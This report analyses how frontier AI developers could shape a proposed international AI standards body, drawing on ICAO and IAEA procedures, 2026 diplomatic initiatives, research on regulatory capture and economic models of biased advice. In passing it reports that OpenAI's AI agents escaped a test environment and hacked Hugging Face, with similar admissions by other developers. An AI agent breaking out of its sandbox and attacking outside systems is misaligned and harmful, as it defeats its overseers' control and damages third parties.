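# How frontier AI developers could influence an international AI standards body: lessons from aviation and nuclear power

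## What are ICAO and the IAEA, and what AI standards body is being proposed?

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are intergovernmental organisations that write safety standards for two useful but dangerous technologies. ICAO, based in Montreal, covers civil aviation. The IAEA, based in Vienna, covers the peaceful use of nuclear energy and also checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Only governments vote in either organisation. But most engineers who know how a wing or a reactor vessel fails work for airlines, manufacturers, reactor vendors and plant operators, so both agencies need companies' help and companies have regular ways of reaching them.

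Since 2023, politicians, researchers and AI companies have proposed a comparable organisation for artificial intelligence, but as of December 2026 it does not exist. Its members would be governments, and it would set safety standards for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and perhaps check whether anyone follows them. The frontier developers are the small number of companies that train those models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. How much they could shape the standards they would have to meet can only be inferred from the two older agencies and from AI standard-setting so far.

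In this report, access means being present when people write or apply a standard. Influence means changing the outcome. Capture means outcomes that mainly serve a narrow interest. Influence can benefit everyone, as when a company's engineer notices that a proposed test measures the wrong thing and gets it corrected.

### How ICAO makes a standard

ICAO grew out of a conference in Chicago in late 1944, where more than 50 nations negotiated the Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention). ICAO's standards and recommended practices now fill 19 technical annexes, and countries model their own aviation law on them, according to the newsletter Regroup Playbook.

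A new standard usually starts in a panel of specialists on one subject, nominated by governments and international organisations. The panel sends its draft to the Air Navigation Commission, a standing body of technical experts whom states nominate and ICAO's Council appoints. The Commission reviews the draft, sends it to all member states and interested international organisations for comment, and reviews it again in light of their replies. The draft then goes to the Council, which has 36 elected member states. Article 90 of the Convention requires a two-thirds majority of the Council to adopt an annex or an amendment to one. Member states then have at least three months to register disapproval, and only a majority of them can block the standard, so the Council's vote is nearly final. The process normally takes about two years from the Commission's first review to the date the standard applies.

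These bodies acted unusually fast to ban lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, where they can start fires that are hard to put out. ICAO's Dangerous Goods Panel declined to recommend a ban in October 2015. The Air Navigation Commission disagreed in January 2016, and the Council adopted the ban that February, effective 1 April. The ban is in ICAO's Technical Instructions, a manual that one of the annexes requires states to follow and that ICAO can amend more quickly than the annex itself. The United States did not write the ban into its own regulations until March 2019.

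That last step is the one that matters to an airline, because ICAO has no police and cannot ground an aircraft. It audits how well states supervise aviation, and the states' own regulators supervise the companies. States do not have to adopt every standard. Article 38 of the Convention allows a state that finds it impracticable to comply to "file a difference", which means notifying ICAO of how its own rules depart from the standard. The state has 60 days to do this for an amended standard. ICAO then informs the other members.

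ICAO standards are binding, but a state can opt out, and other states can see that it has done so and may penalise it. Under Article 33, other countries must recognise a state's certificates of airworthiness and pilots' licences only if its requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. A government that drops below that minimum puts its airlines' access to foreign airports at risk.

### How the IAEA makes a standard, and what it can enforce

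The IAEA published its first safety standard in 1958, a year after its founding. By March 2024 it had 134 in print and was revising about a fifth of them, according to *Overview of the IAEA Safety Standards* (Delattre, 2024), a set of training slides by the head of the section responsible for the standards. The standards come in three tiers. The Safety Fundamentals state one objective and ten principles, the Safety Requirements set out what states and operators must do to protect people and the environment, and the Safety Guides recommend how to do it.

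To revise its requirements for the design of nuclear power plants, for example, the IAEA first has its secretariat prepare a short plan for the document. The relevant safety standards committees review the plan. There are five committees, which cover nuclear safety, radiation safety, waste, transport, and emergency preparedness. The Commission on Safety Standards, which sits above them, then confirms the document's place in the series. According to Delattre, IAEA staff then draft the text with experts from regulators, industry and "other interested parties" in member states. The committees check the draft and release it to member states, which have 120 days to comment. The committees then review how the drafters dealt with the comments, editors clean up the text, and the Commission endorses it. The Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, approves Fundamentals and Requirements. Safety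 Guides need only the approval of the Director General, who heads the agency.

Industry helps write the first draft, but companies have no seat of their own at the final stage. The IAEA's *Terms of Reference Commission on Safety Standards* reserve membership of the Commission for senior officials with responsibilities in national regulatory organisations. Member states nominate them and pay for their travel, and the Director General appoints them for four years. Non-governmental bodies may attend only as observers, at the Director General's invitation. This division of labour is sensible in principle, but how well it works depends on whether the officials can recognise when a draft suits industry but is not a good standard.

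Most states have no obligation to follow IAEA safety standards. The standards bind the agency in its own activities and states in operations that the agency assists. Adoption is otherwise voluntary, although many regulators base their national rules on the standards.

The IAEA's reputation for toughness comes from its safeguards, which are inspections to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. They are based on legally binding agreements with states. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons obliges every member without nuclear weapons to conclude such an agreement. Inspectors then visit the state's facilities, check its records of nuclear material against what they find, and install seals and cameras. If the Board concludes that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the matter to the UN Security Council. Safeguards inspectors look for missing uranium and plutonium,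 and leave reactor safety to the national regulator.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO standard | Member states, unless they file a difference | National regulators check companies; ICAO audits states |
| IAEA safety standard | The IAEA itself and operations it assists; other states only if they adopt it | National regulators; IAEA review missions at a state's request |
| IAEA safeguards agreement | The state that signed it | IAEA inspectors |

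People who call for "an IAEA for AI" nearly always mean the bottom row. If governments copied the agency's safety standards instead, the result would have less legal force than ICAO's standards.

### Five ways in for companies

Company preferences, people and information reach the two agencies through five main channels. An observer seat lets an industry association speak and submit papers at meetings, but not vote. A seconded expert works for the agency while a government or another employer supplies or pays for them. A national champion is a company whose success its government treats as a national interest, so the government's delegates may argue the company's case. Private audits are checks by non-governmental bodies, often founded or paid by the industry, and can determine in practice what counts as compliance. Data dependence means that a regulator has to rely on a company's figures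 because it cannot measure an engine or a reactor itself.

All five also give the agencies information they would otherwise lack, such as test results, working experience and early warning that a rule will not work. An AI body would want the same information from frontier developers.

### What people have proposed for AI

An early comparison with the IAEA came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which such a body would regulate. In 2023 its leaders proposed an international authority for the most powerful future AI systems. In the passages that Regroup Playbook quotes, the authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a company deploys a model. It would leave national issues to individual countries. OpenAI's leaders also suggested that companies might begin voluntarily, by adopting parts of what such an agency would one day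 require. If they did, the industry would already have established practices when the agency started work.

That summer, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sorted the possible tasks of international AI governance into four model institutions. The standards body is the one they called the Advanced AI Governance Organization. It would set norms and standards, help countries put them into practice, and possibly monitor compliance, "either independently or in association with industry groups". The other three would establish a scientific position on the risks, rather like the UN's climate panel, spread access to advanced AI, and pool researchers for safety work. As precedents for the standards body, they listed ICAO, the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. They expected difficulty in getting states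 to take part, keeping standards up to date with fast-moving technology, and limiting the body's scope.

Three of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI, and another did contract work for OpenAI while holding a university post. People paid by AI developers were therefore helping to design the proposed standards body three years before any government asked for one. That is no reason to dismiss the paper, since the remaining authors came from universities and the paper openly acknowledges its gaps.

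On 21 September 2026, Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It followed several security incidents. In July, OpenAI had said that its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* mentions similar admissions by Anthropic and Meta. The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable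 verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

Støre told the Norwegian outlet VG that concerns voiced by representatives of AI companies had prompted the initiative (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). Over the summer, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had publicly backed a "global standards body", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had urged Washington to lead on shared international standards for frontier AI. Developers therefore helped put the subject on the agenda. It is hard to say whether this counts as influence in their own favour, because in this case they were asking for supervision.

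Press reports differ on how many countries signed, but the only count that can be verified is 20 countries and the European Commission at launch. The published text carries 22 names, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the Commission. This matches the count of 22 leaders from 20 countries in the President of the Republic of Finland's Finnish-language press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The headline of InfoCom's Greek report, *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), gives 22 countries, evidently by counting names. A day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026) reported 21 countries plus the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, so another government may have joined overnight. Only Regroup Playbook, writing later, gives "more than 30", which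 could well be right, since the appeal stayed open for endorsement.

Which countries are missing matters more than the total. Stanciuc lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as missing. The first two lead the world in AI, and without them a standards body would be writing rules for models that others build. China is promoting a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, and some developers plan their own standards authority.

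The appeal changes no law. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it also creates no agency and does not say which capabilities would trigger a meeting. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected to the whole approach. He argued that society is losing control of the companies, not of a technology, and that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could enforce existing law against developers today (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He has a point about the timing, but enforcing European law would not produce a shared standard for countries outside Europe, and governments could pursue both efforts.

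France, absent in September, held its own meeting on 9 November. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards. President Macron later said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. Company leaders therefore had a much larger role than observers, since they signed the same commitments as heads of government.

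Two weeks later, on 23 November, the UN and Barbados hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by independent and credible oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that at the closing press conference he called on states only to "begin discussions" on such a framework, which they could easily do several years before completing one.

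Guterres wants coordinated testing, baseline transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he hopes for comparable assessments and common terminology across different national approaches, so he was not asking for one set of world rules. The Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes the hosts' closing declaration as a political appeal and reports no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing.

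The UN's follow-up has been fairly limited so far. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to every member state, first met in July 2026, and the General Assembly has provided for a second session in New York in 2027. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first session had never before taken part in discussions on AI. An Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supplies evidence for the Dialogue. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that when the panel published its first thematic brief in September, Guterres encouraged experts from frontier labs to engage with it. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, has said he will urge his successor to pay special attention to AI, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*. Outside the UN,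 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20.

### ICAO or the IAEA as the model?

Stubb would personally like a new UN institution similar to the IAEA, although InfoCom reports that he has left the form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the UN. Støre made the same comparison. Regroup Playbook makes the case for ICAO, starting with the history of the two technologies. Governments tightly restricted nuclear technology from the beginning, and the IAEA's job was to police scarce materials and state-run plants. AI is already part of daily life, as flying is, and private companies sell it across borders. Software is also easy to copy and change, which would make nuclear-style inspections close to impossible.

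There is also a political argument for modelling an AI body on ICAO. At Chicago, the Americans wanted open competition in the air, while the British wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. They never really settled this. The delegates left routes and landing rights to bilateral deals and agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilot licences, where their interests coincided. An ICAO for AI could likewise negotiate safety standards multilaterally and handle export controls separately. It could also borrow aviation's incident reporting system, under which pilots, airlines and manufacturers disclose honest mistakes without fear that a court will use the disclosure against them. In his message to Barbados, Macron suggested making market access conditional on signing up to the Paris principles, which resembles the pressure that leads countries to follow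 ICAO's standards.

The argument for the IAEA is that some governments may not want to enforce the rules. ICAO relies on national regulators, which mostly works because hardly any state gains from certifying unsafe aircraft. With AI, Ho and colleagues warn that the geopolitical benefits of rapid development may make states reluctant to regulate adequately. A body that depends on the developer's home regulator would then be weakest where the danger is greatest. The signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian appeal also asked for verification, and ICAO does not inspect companies.

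AI also depends on hardware. Training a leading model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could in principle count and whose sale export controls already restrict. But monitoring chips would become less effective over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Inspectors who monitored only the largest data centres might keep track of the newest models but miss equally capable ones that smaller groups could build a few years later.

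A harder problem for the IAEA model is who would submit to inspection. The non-proliferation treaty, in force since 1970, requires full safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily, at facilities they choose. An AI agency with real inspectors would need the United States and China to accept mandatory inspections of their leading companies, which the nuclear powers have never accepted for themselves. They might agree if AI incidents get worse, but for the next few years governments seem more likely to start with a drafting process like ICAO's and standards about as binding as the IAEA's advisory ones, and to argue about inspection later.

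The choice matters to developers because it would affect what they try to influence. In an ICAO-like body, they would probably focus on the drafting panels and their own national regulators. In a body with inspectors, they would care most about what the inspectors may examine and whose instruments they use.

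## Why does expertise turn access into influence?

A company that sends someone to a drafting meeting has access, but it has influence only if the outcome would have been different without it. Suppose an international AI standards body asks frontier developers how capable a model should be before it needs extra safeguards, and adopts the threshold they suggest. The developers had influence only if the body would have chosen a different threshold from its own tests. Their influence could make the standard better or worse.

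Judging influence therefore requires comparing the standard a body adopts with the one it would have chosen on independent information. Nobody can observe that second standard, because it never existed. Companies' approval of the adopted standard is not a reliable substitute, since they sometimes like a rule for the same reasons as everyone else. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule matching a group's wishes does not by itself prove capture.

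Counting how often officials mention a company is not a much better measure of its influence. Love's analysis of 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023, summarised by Tran and colleagues, found that roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record that would hold up in court. But research by Yackee and colleagues, in the same summary, finds that businesses do have disproportionate influence on final rules.

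Successive drafts of a standard are probably the most useful evidence of a company's influence. ICAO and the IAEA both circulate drafts for comment and then revise them, so a researcher with access to the drafts and comments could check which changes followed a company's submission and whether anyone else had offered evidence for them. An AI body could make this easy by publishing its drafts, the comments and its reasons for each change.

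### When influence becomes capture

One lax standard does not amount to capture, since it could be a mistake. The OECD's *Preventing Policy Capture* (2017) applies the term to public decisions that are "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest towards a specific interest". *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) requires both that the outcome go against the public interest and that it result from industry's influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a bad rule that a government writes without industry influence is not capture, and neither is a good rule that companies persuade it to adopt.

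People disagree about what the public interest in AI is. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, and every other goal came up in fewer than half. This disagreement is a little less of a problem for a body that sets only safety standards, since it can at least ask whether a standard makes serious accidents less likely.

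Information capture is the form of capture most closely related to expertise. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term for companies that gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than others can deal with. Wei and colleagues use it more broadly, for any way in which industry shapes what policymakers know, including steering them towards some questions and away from others, and withholding information.

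Tran and colleagues looked for Wagner's version in AI policy and mostly did not find it. They collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from 10 US federal agencies, and extracted the sources each one cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and more law. This is decent evidence that AI companies are not overwhelming American officials with citations. It is little evidence about the information that only a developer has, because unpublished test results would not show up as citations, and a company can ask for a private meeting to share them.

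### What policy experts report about AI companies

Wei and colleagues studied how companies try to influence AI policy in the United States. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, including one with a group. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four in Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible mechanisms of influence and asked which mattered most.

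| Mechanism | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and computing power that shape research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Deference to technical experts and well-known executives | 7 |
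| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events and ties to journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Political money, and favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying or disrupting a process | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Several other mechanisms, including the revolving door between government and industry, personal networks, and influence over private auditors, each came up in three to six interviews.

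Several of the mechanisms near the top work best when the company knows more than the official does. One former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared it to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows far better and can always add to. Other interviewees complained about what companies leave out. For example, OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, when companies still normally released some of that information. Only one expert mentioned information overload, which agrees with what Tran and colleagues found in the public comments. Developers seem to gain more by withholding information than by sending a lot of it.

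Only one person, an employee of a European think tank, mentioned procedural obstruction. They suggested that some companies could be deliberately delaying or disrupting the work of AI standard-setting bodies.

These counts measure the number of interviews in which a mechanism came up as important, not how much effect it had. The sample was small and not random, the table may have prompted some of the answers, and a developer's lobbyist would surely have described the same meetings differently. Wei and colleagues also warn that capture in international institutions may look very different. Most of their interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy, but the majority worried that it might obtain weak rules or none. Economists have traditionally worried about the opposite, that big companies will ask for heavy rules to keep out competitors, but only three interviewees discussed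 using AI policy to affect competition.

A later and harsher study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), examined news articles about large global AI events. It found 27 established patterns of corporate capture, and techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The study is better evidence of attempted influence than of changed outcomes, because news articles are a reasonable source for what companies do but a poor one for what governments would have decided otherwise.

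### A model of biased advice

One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described a congressional hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange's representatives, including former senior officials, offered "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and claims that suited the company. Much expert advice is a similar mix. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to those who know more, and that in technology these are dominant companies with an interest in the answer. Economists have a standard model of this situation, from which they draw a surprisingly definite conclusion about what an ignorant but sensible body should do.

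The model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In a simple version, the right standard is a number θ between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. In the threshold example, 0 would be the strictest threshold anyone could propose and 1 the laxest. The developer knows θ. The body doesn't, but wants its standard y to be as close to θ as possible, so its loss is the squared error (y − θ)². The developer wants y to be higher than θ by a fixed amount b, so its loss is (y − θ − b)². Both know b. The developer can say anything without penalty, and the body cannot check whether it is true.

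Suppose b is 0.2. Exact reporting then fails, because if the body believed every report, a developer who knew that θ was 0.5 would report 0.7. If the body subtracted 0.2 from every report to correct for this, the developer would report 0.9.

The body can still believe a vaguer statement. Sobel and Crawford proved that in every equilibrium, the adviser in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth. With b = 0.2 there can be at most two intervals, and the boundary between them is at 0.1. If the developer says "low", the body's best guess is the middle of the lower interval, 0.05. If it says "high", the best guess is 0.55. A developer who knows that θ is 0.1 would like a standard of 0.3, which is 0.25 away from both guesses, so it has no reason to prefer either message. It prefers to say "low" when θ is below 0.1 and "high" when θ is above 0.1, so the body can believe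 what it says.

Nine times out of ten the developer says "high", and the body learns only that the right answer is not in the strictest tenth of the range. The body could instead ignore the developer or let the developer choose the standard.

| What the body does | How the error arises | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Decides without advice | It always picks 0.5, so the error is 1/12 | 0.083 |
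| Takes advice, then decides | (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12 | 0.061 |
| Lets the developer decide | The standard is always 0.2 too high, so the error is 0.2² | 0.040 |

Of these options, the body does best by letting the regulated company decide, even though it knows that every standard will be too lax by 0.2, because a fixed error of that size does less harm than guessing. The body's officials are doing their job properly, and nobody has bribed or deceived them. Their lack of knowledge is enough to make handing over the decision sensible.

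*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that handing over control beats asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. In the example, the developer's advice becomes worthless once b reaches 0.25, but the body still does better by delegating than by deciding alone until b reaches about 0.29.

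The body can also delegate within limits. If it announces in advance that it will accept nothing above 0.8, the developer gets the standard it wants whenever θ is below 0.6, and the standard is 0.8 in all other cases. The expected error falls to about 0.029. Dessein found that a decision-maker who instead keeps the right to veto a choice afterwards is usually worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. If an AI body worked like ICAO, the council's final vote on an industry draft might therefore protect it less than limits that governments set before the drafting began.

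The better remedy is for the body to run its own tests. Once these bring its expected squared error below 0.040, it no longer gains by handing over the whole decision. That threshold corresponds to a typical error of 0.2, so the body can know less than the developer as long as its typical error is smaller than the developer's bias. But progress towards that point could be uneven. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, found that when the decision-maker has some information of its own, the expert's messages may become less informative. Modest testing capacity might therefore help less than its budget suggests.

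### When a second adviser helps

A standards body without its own laboratories could try asking more than one company. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) adds a second adviser to the model, who also knows the truth and speaks after hearing the first. Whether this helps depends on whether the two advisers are biased in the same direction or in opposite directions.

If both advisers want a higher number than the body does and know about each other, the body should listen only to the less biased one. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, the advisers' biases are 1/40 and 1/9. Listening to the less biased adviser alone leaves the body with an expected error of 0.0083. If neither adviser knew about the other, the body could combine their reports and reduce the error to 0.0081. But when they do know, giving weight to both raises the error to at least 0.0247, because the more biased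 adviser's presence distorts what the other is willing to reveal.

Advisers with opposed biases are much more useful. Suppose that θ is 0.5, that the first adviser wants a lower standard, and that the second wants 0.7, which is 0.2 too high. The body adopts the first adviser's number unless the second demands one at least 0.4 higher. If the first adviser understates θ as 0.45, the second can object and get 0.85, which is closer to 0.7. The first adviser then ends up with a far higher standard than if it had been honest. If the first adviser says 0.5, the second gains nothing by objecting, because it would have to demand at least 0.9, which is no closer to 0.7 than 0.5 is.

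This threat keeps the first adviser honest whenever θ is below 0.6. Above that, the objection would have to exceed 1, which everyone knows the right answer can't do, so the body settles on 0.8. Its expected error over the whole range is only about 0.005. Opposed advisers can be worth hearing together even when each would reveal nothing alone. But Krishna and Morgan found that two advisers with biases of 0.5 or more reveal nothing, alone or together, because each would give the same answer whatever the facts were.

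The number of developers involved in an AI standards body therefore matters less than what they disagree about. All of them probably want tests to be cheap and disclosure to be limited, so a fifth developer would add little to what the first says on those questions. On other questions they compete. Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models in the EU's AI Act, and one thought that large companies may want their existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them. A rival has good reason to point out the flaws in a proposal like that.

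The OECD similarly advises governments to engage stakeholders with diverging interests. But in Krishna and Morgan's model, both advisers know the truth. A campaign group that wants a stricter standard but has never been able to examine the AI system in question can't credibly contradict the developer on the details. An AI standards body that wanted real opposition would have to give such groups, or technical experts working for them, enough access to check the developer's claims.

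### What the model leaves out

The developer in the model can lie freely, but in practice some claims come with evidence that others can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the Sobel-Crawford approach with an older one, due to Grossman and Milgrom, in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie. That constraint helps the standards body a great deal, at least if the body knows that the information exists. A developer with good test results will show them, so the body starts to suspect that silent developers have bad results, which gives developers with mediocre results a reason to show theirs too. This works less well if nobody outside the company knows which tests it ran.

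The model also has only one round. Real developers would meet the same officials for years, and a company that misled them once would find it harder to persuade them later. This encourages honesty, but Krishna and Morgan cite work by Ottaviani and Sørensen in which experts who care only about seeming right ignore their own information and follow whoever spoke before them. In a small field where most people know each other, experts might agree partly for this reason.

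Penalties for lying to the body, such as fines or loss of access to a market, would also deter developers from some exaggerations. But a penalty only works if someone can discover the lie, so the body would still need to be able to check developers' claims.

Two further simplifications make the model too optimistic about delegation. First, it assumes that the developer has perfect knowledge. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026, which suggests that developers don't always know what their systems will do. If the body lets a developer decide, it gets the developer's mistakes as well as its bias. Second, the model assumes that the question has already been chosen. Agenda-setting, the mechanism that Wei and colleagues' experts mentioned most, affects which number the body debates, so the body could choose an excellent threshold for one danger and never discuss another.

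### Four tests for a channel

Put together, the model and its omissions suggest four questions to ask about any route by which developers might reach a standards body:

1. What would the body lack without industry? If it could decide nearly as well alone, a company with a seat is merely present.
2. Can anyone else supply it? The alternative could be a university, an AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced models) or the standards body's own staff. Their error has to be smaller than the developer's bias, but they don't need to match its expertise.
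3. Do the suppliers' interests conflict on this question? Several companies that want the same answer are little better than one.
4. Could the body detect a slanted contribution? This depends on whether it can see the underlying evidence, repeat the work, or compare the claim with what happens later.

A channel gives developers the most influence when the standards body would lose a lot of information without it, nobody else can supply that information, the suppliers all want the same thing, and a slant would go unnoticed. The more information the body would lose, the more it benefits from the channel, so closing a channel because it gives developers a lot of influence can be a mistake. The body could instead change the other three conditions and still get the information.

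Suppose a developer tells the body that a proposed test of hacking ability wrongly flags harmless models. The body may badly need this information and have no other way to learn how the test performs on unreleased systems. If a safety institute has run the same test, officials can compare results. A competitor whose models already pass might defend the test, although it might also welcome an easier one. The body's staff can judge the claim for themselves if the developer supplies the models' full outputs. If it supplies only a summary, they have to decide how far to trust a company that would benefit from dropping the test.

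## Do frontier developers really have a near-monopoly on expertise?

Expertise gives developers influence only if a standards body cannot easily get it elsewhere, and many people assume it can't. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, writes that a few companies control much of the computing power, money, expertise and access to the most advanced systems. He gives no figures, and the available figures support his claim much more strongly for some kinds of expertise than for others.

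Expertise here means knowing how to train a frontier model, knowing how to test one, having access to unreleased models and internal records, and having the computing power to repeat a result. A frontier developer has all four for its own models. Outsiders have a good deal of some and almost none of others.

### Knowing how to train a frontier model

Companies train almost all the leading models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, uses a list of notable models maintained by the research group Epoch AI. Of the 95 models on the list for 2025, companies produced 87, companies and universities together produced five, and universities alone produced one.

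No single company dominates the list, though. OpenAI made 19 of the models, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7, and more than a dozen other organisations made the rest. Epoch also includes models outside the frontier if researchers cite them heavily, so concentration among the very best models is probably greater. But the best models are also close competitors. In March 2026 Anthropic's top model was only 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Quartz, and the margin had swung back and forth since early 2025. A standards body could therefore ask one developer about another's claims.

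Some of the skill also exists outside companies. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, trained a model called OLMo 3.1 Think 32B that roughly matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Stanford HAI credits careful selection of the training data. These benchmarks don't establish that the two models are equal overall, but the result suggests that a small team can be highly skilled at training models.

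The jobs that new AI PhDs take are another measure of who holds this knowledge. The table shows these jobs for the United States and Canada, using survey figures that Stanford HAI charts. The government numbers are the totals minus the other two categories.

| First job | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 (77%) | 288 (65%) |
| Academia | 79 (22%) | 145 (33%) |
| Government | 3 (1%) | 9 (2%) |

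Industry hired about as many people in 2024 as in 2022, while universities took most of the increase. This doesn't look like a worsening brain drain. Industry's share of new US PhDs in computing as a whole also hardly changed, going from 60.4% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association. Fortune (2025) puts the share at 70% for AI-related PhDs in 2023, using a broader definition of the field.

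The government row is worrying because nine people is a tiny intake for all the public agencies of two countries, even if experienced staff join later. The PhD figures probably overstate frontier developers' hold on AI research in general, since "industry" includes banks and chipmakers. But a doctorate rarely teaches anyone to keep a training run going across tens of thousands of chips, which people mostly learn inside the companies, so the figures probably understate developers' hold on practical training skills.

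A standards body would need to know enough to judge a developer's claim that a safeguard is impossible or too expensive, but it would seldom need to train a frontier model itself. Rival developers, academics and former employees can often help it assess such claims.

### Knowing how to test one

Testing takes different skills. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, evaluators have to find the tools and instructions that bring out a model's full ability. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it really solved a problem, or failed only because the question was faulty. IFP thinks industry already excels at testing general capability.

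Governments have built their own testing teams. The strongest is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before and after release. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, AISI calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team devoted to advanced AI risks. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

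| | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | £66 million | $10 million from Congress, or about $15 million with a loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total staff |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies |
| Publishes its findings | Yes | Stopped in June 2026 |

Two reports of the funding gap between CAISI and Britain's AISI differ because only one includes a loan to CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) counts only CAISI's $10 million in other funding and puts it at about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of the two-year, $10 million loan and says that AISI has almost six times as much. By either count, the United States spends far less than Britain on checking AI developers, though most of the leading ones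 are based there.

AISI has shown that outsiders can find vulnerabilities that matter to developers. Transformer reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several that AISI found. They list none from CAISI, although people in Washington rate its technical staff highly. The developers chose what to publish, so the lists aren't a fair comparison of the two institutes, but they are good evidence that a government team can do useful work on the newest models.

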